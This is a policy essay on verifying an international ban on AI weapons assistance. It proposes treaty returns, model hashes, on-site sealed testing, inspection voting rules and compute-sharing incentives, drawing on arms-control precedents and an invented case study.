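*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that others can check. A state could report that a named evaluator put 500 questions to a particular model on 3 March, with its safeguards off, and that experts judged 12 of the answers useful to a weapons maker. Another evaluator could repeat that test, but could not check a general statement that the state's models are safe.

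| Part of the return | What the state reports | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | Each model's developer, size, training site and users, and whether anyone can download it | All members |
| Tests | Who tested the model, when, for which kinds of weapon, and with which safeguards off | All members see a broad score; the office sees the exact one |
| Safeguards | What the model refuses, who monitors its use, and which customers are exempt | All members, without details that would help someone get round them |
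| Incidents | Workable help with a weapon, stolen weights, failed safeguards | The office within days; members later |
| Responsible bodies | The regulator, its legal powers, a named official, and who pays the evaluators | The public |

The entry on incidents should include cases in which a model gave workable help but nobody was hurt. California's law apparently leaves these cases out. The entry on safeguards should list any exemptions for the state's own armed forces. A government may refuse to describe what its armed forces do with a model, but it could still report that the model exists and who is responsible for it.

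Smith and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident digital records to show when officials created, changed or sent a BWC document. The same technique could tie a return to a particular model. A developer would run the model's weights file through a standard calculation that produces a short code, called a hash. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can rebuild the model from it. Visitors could repeat the calculation on the developer's machine to confirm they were testing the model in the return, without taking a copy. They would also have to check the computers that serve customers, because a company could declare one model and sell another.

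The official who signs the return should confirm that the list is complete as well as accurate. Leaving out a model would then make the signed confirmation false, and a false statement is easier to pursue than a blank on a form. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear declarations for both completeness and accuracy.

### Reading a return and asking about a gap

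Zakaria and Naik want a designated body to assess BWC returns alongside other data, grade each state on a scale and hear appeals. A state that sent nothing would be rated "incomplete compliance", which would not mean it was breaking the treaty. If a state's measures stayed inadequate for more than five years despite help, it could face a closer review and visits. Five years is fair for an understaffed ministry, but AI companies release several generations of models in that time.

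An AI office could have 60 days to read each return and publish a list of missing or contradictory entries. It could use software for the first reading, and Smith and colleagues think AI could find inconsistencies within a state's reports. The office should not declare any state compliant, because it would be reviewing documents, not conduct.

A well-informed reader can add to a company's own assessment, as METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. The review was about AI that speeds up AI research, but a reader of weapons tests could face the same kind of borderline case.

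The company also had the right to remove unpublished information from what METR wrote. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Any reader of an AI return should have at least that right, which is more than the composite text would have given biological inspectors.

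Any member should be able to question a return. The office could forward the question within two days, give the state 14 days to answer, and send the answer to every member. The office could also send every state a few questions each year, some of them chosen at random. This might keep states from taking questions as accusations, but nobody has tried it.

The record better supports a rule against adding new accusations halfway through a case, as Russia did at the 2022 meeting on Ukraine. A state should have to submit its questions and evidence at the start, and open a separate case if it finds more.

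The United States and China may develop a procedure of their own. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the American think tank IAPS, includes consultation and a review after each incident, with technical officials and company representatives taking part. Such a review could easily grow into a way of asking about missing models. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that the talks are vulnerable to worries about access, verification and which side gains more.

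### When outsiders may visit or run tests

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuous access like its employees have. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and called their access the key step for making any commitment to slow down verifiable. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving METR such access in October and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

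In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This is a fair criticism of an arrangement in which the company picks the evaluators and can edit what they publish. An international agreement could keep the resident evaluators but have the office appoint and pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also considers alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits.

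The draft treaty would put far more people on site. It calls for continuous checks at every cluster larger than 16 H100s, and for American and Chinese auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include inspectors at computing sites, six include short-notice inspections of suspected sites, and five protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection deserves more attention, given how much defectors revealed about Soviet and Iraqi weapons. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any contract that required their silence.

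Inspectors at a data centre can detect a large training run more easily than dangerous advice. The draft's commentary acknowledges that checking whether someone is creating a new AI is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous. To verify a ban on weapons assistance, testing the model would usually be more useful than monitoring the chips.

Evaluators could get access in stages. They would start with records, then question the model as an ordinary customer would, then test it with the safeguards off, and examine its internal workings only if a specific question remained. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly describes several levels of assurance. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, such as military data centres.

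To test a model with its safeguards off, evaluators could bring sealed questions to the host's building and put them to the model on a machine with no network connection. Experts from both sides would grade the answers there, and only the scores would leave the building. This would prevent the host from training the model on the questions in advance and the visitors from taking the weights. The model could still recognise that it was being tested.

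The most important rule determines who can stop a visit. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Chemical Weapons Convention does not let a state refuse a short-notice inspection requested by another member. The treaty's 41-member executive council has 12 hours to cancel the inspection, but only by a three-quarters majority, which is 31 votes if every member votes.

The draft treaty is much weaker here because its council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and would need consensus to approve an inspection. Each could therefore block inspections of its own sites, much as the permanent members of the Security Council can under the BWC. The other terms are strict. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime, and each country could receive up to 20 inspections a year.

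Even the chemical treaty's rule would not be enough, because no state has ever used it. One likely reason is that requesting an inspection amounts to a public accusation. An AI agreement could avoid this by triggering a visit automatically when a state misses its deadline for answering a question.

A ban on AI weapons assistance could also penalize refusal to cooperate with inspectors. Under the draft treaty, if inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operator has to switch the chips off. A host that delays an inspection therefore risks losing the use of its chips, whereas BWC members lose nothing by stalling.

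### Changing the rules without consensus

BWC members have not substantially expanded their forms since 1991. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use exports, has also had trouble making changes. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia used the consensus rule to hold up changes to the group's lists, and that other members then adopted their own controls outside the group.

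The draft treaty would partly solve this by letting the head of its technical body immediately change the limits on training, the cluster size that triggers monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so the United States or China could still keep it from lasting longer.

Governments could instead set different rules for amending the treaty and its technical annex. Changes to the ban or the right to visit would require unanimous agreement. The office could propose changes to reporting limits, test methods and questions on the form, and these would take effect after 90 days unless more than a third of members objected. The UN's shipping agency updates many safety rules in a similar way.

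Some governments would be bound by rules they had voted against, and their national parliaments might object. Members could reduce this risk by letting the annex change only what states report, not what the treaty forbids, and by having each change expire after three years unless they renew it.

### An invented case: the missing model

Suppose two countries, Arden and Belmar, belong to an agreement with these rules and a 30-member council. Arden files its return on time and lists four models. Analysts in Belmar then find a paper in which Arden's scientists thank a state computing centre for seven weeks' use of 900 H100s. On the earlier assumption about efficiency, that comes to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the reporting limit, but Arden's return lists no model trained at that centre.

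| Day | Under the invented agreement | Nearest equivalent under the BWC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Belmar sends a question through the office, which tells Arden to keep the model and its records | Belmar can ask Arden privately |
| 14 | Arden replies that the model is for vaccine research and does not count | Arden can give the same answer or none |
| 21 | The office replies that purpose is irrelevant and asks for the missing entry | No office may judge the answer |
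| 35 | Arden misses the second deadline, and the office schedules a visit | Belmar can call a meeting of all members |
| 37 | A vote to stop the visit fails | The meeting needs Arden's consent to reach a finding |
| 42 | Four visitors arrive | Belmar can go to the Security Council, where it may face a veto |

Under BWC rules, the case could stall on day 14 because Belmar could not test Arden's answer. The later steps would attract publicity but probably produce no evidence.

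The outcome of the vote on day 37 depends on the default, which is that the visit proceeds unless the council stops it. Arden and Belmar cannot vote, and stopping the visit takes three quarters of the other 28 council members, or 21. Nine vote to stop it, 11 vote to let it proceed and eight abstain, so it goes ahead. If the visit had needed approval from a majority of the 28, the same votes would have blocked it, because 11 is short of the 15 required. Abstentions are likely in such disputes, as the Security Council's vote on Russia's complaint showed.

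At the computing centre, the visitors compare job records with electricity use, find the model and record its hash. They ask it 300 sealed questions. Experts judge that 40 of the answers would materially help someone make an animal virus more dangerous, and the model has no safeguards. Arden keeps one room closed, and the visitors mention this in their report.

They have now established that Arden left out a model it had to declare, and that the model can give dangerous help. This does not show that Arden wanted a weapon, because vaccine researchers might need the same model, so the penalty should be for the omission. Arden gets 30 days to correct its return and restrict access to the model, and it cannot vote until it has done both. If other members suspect a weapons programme, they will need a full investigation and probably information from someone inside.

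The case could still stall if Arden turned the visitors away, or if it had copied the model elsewhere before they came. The agreement could attach consequences to a refusal but could not make Arden admit them. Belmar would be better off if Arden had rented the chips from a foreign cloud company, since that company's government could produce the records without Arden's help.

### Objections to returns and visits

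Detailed returns could help the people they are meant to stop. Anthropic gives this as one reason for not publishing everything about its safety work. Leaving out the dangerous questions and answers would remove most of the risk, but a thief could still use a list of scores to choose which model to steal. Members would therefore see only broad scores, and the office could withhold those until the developer had fixed any serious weakness. Members also need to learn how to test. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests that the United States and China share some ways of testing whether models can discover new pathogens, but keep the exchange limited. Some risk would remain, because a government with a secret weapons programme can join an agreement and read what members receive, as the Soviet Union could under the BWC.

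The opposite worry is that thin returns would reassure people without good reason. As the earlier example of clean returns showed, a return lowers suspicion only if it is harder for cheats to produce than for honest states. An AI return could meet that test better than a BWC one if its entries had to match records that the state did not write, such as a cloud company's bills or an evaluator's log. UNSCOM's use of suppliers' records in Iraq makes this plausible. But a state that trained a model on its own chips and used its own evaluators could still invent records to match its return.

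Governments might also fail to file long forms, as small and poor states often do with BWC returns. Few would need to file a long form for AI, because the 11 leading developers counted earlier are all in the United States or China. Most governments could send one page that named an official and confirmed that they knew of no covered model. The few long returns could reuse much of what companies already publish. Zakaria and Naik likewise want checks on BWC members to be proportionate to their biological research. But a government could truthfully say it knew of no covered model and still have one on its territory, because a ministry with no technical staff would not notice a powerful model running in a rented building.

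The last problem is that the major powers may refuse inspection, which no drafting can solve. The United States and China each resisted some kinds of visit to biological sites during the protocol talks. In November 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Like the BWC of 1972, the agreement has no means of verification.

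The two governments might accept inspections from each other that they would refuse from an international body. American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear sites for years under the START treaties, with equal rights and confidential talks about disputes. A first AI agreement could allow each side a few visits a year to the other's declared sites. If the governments couldn't agree on visits, intelligence agencies could still compare the returns with satellite images and chip sales, but this arrangement would be much closer to the BWC's confidence-building measures than to a verified ban.

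### What states without frontier AI would want in return

Most countries have no leading AI developer, so under the agreement they would pass laws, watch their data centres and perhaps receive inspectors mainly to control technology that others own. Many would ask for access to AI in exchange, as developing countries asked for access to biotechnology during the protocol talks.

Current policy is instead moving toward tighter controls. American controls on AI chips and the machines that make them already cover dozens of countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that he also supports three further chip-control bills. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply chains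 from risks involving China, according to *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026, citing the Financial Times). Countries outside such groups may reasonably suspect that an agreement on weapons would become another reason to refuse them chips.

The draft treaty uses that fear as an incentive. Members could buy AI chips from one another and run them under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to sell to non-members. This would give governments a strong reason to join, but some would see it as coercion. The nuclear and chemical agencies offer a friendlier incentive by helping members with peaceful uses of the technology.

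Access to AI models might be a weaker offer than it sounds, because anyone can already download good ones. Chips, computing time and trained staff are scarcer. Supplying computing time from monitored data centres would be safer than shipping chips, since the supplier could see roughly how customers used it and cut off a suspected violator. But customers would dislike that the supplier could also cut them off during an unrelated dispute. A compromise might be to guarantee a minimum amount of computing time to any member whose return was up to date, and to require the supplier to explain any refusal in writing within 30 days.

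The record of the BWC talks suggests that Western governments would not accept such a bargain if it let a panel overrule their export decisions. They would be more likely to accept a duty to give reasons for those decisions, although the reasons might be vague. The record also suggests that an AI agreement should pay for inspections and assistance from separate budgets. Otherwise, requests for help could crowd out inspections, as they could have crowded out visits under the Non-Aligned Movement's 1999 proposal.

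Countries are negotiating a similar exchange in an annex to the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement. They would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and in return get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments still had not settled the terms in November and now aim to finish by May 2027. Negotiating an AI agreement would be harder, because the computing time that a poor country wants for medical research might also help it build a weapon, which a vaccine cannot do.
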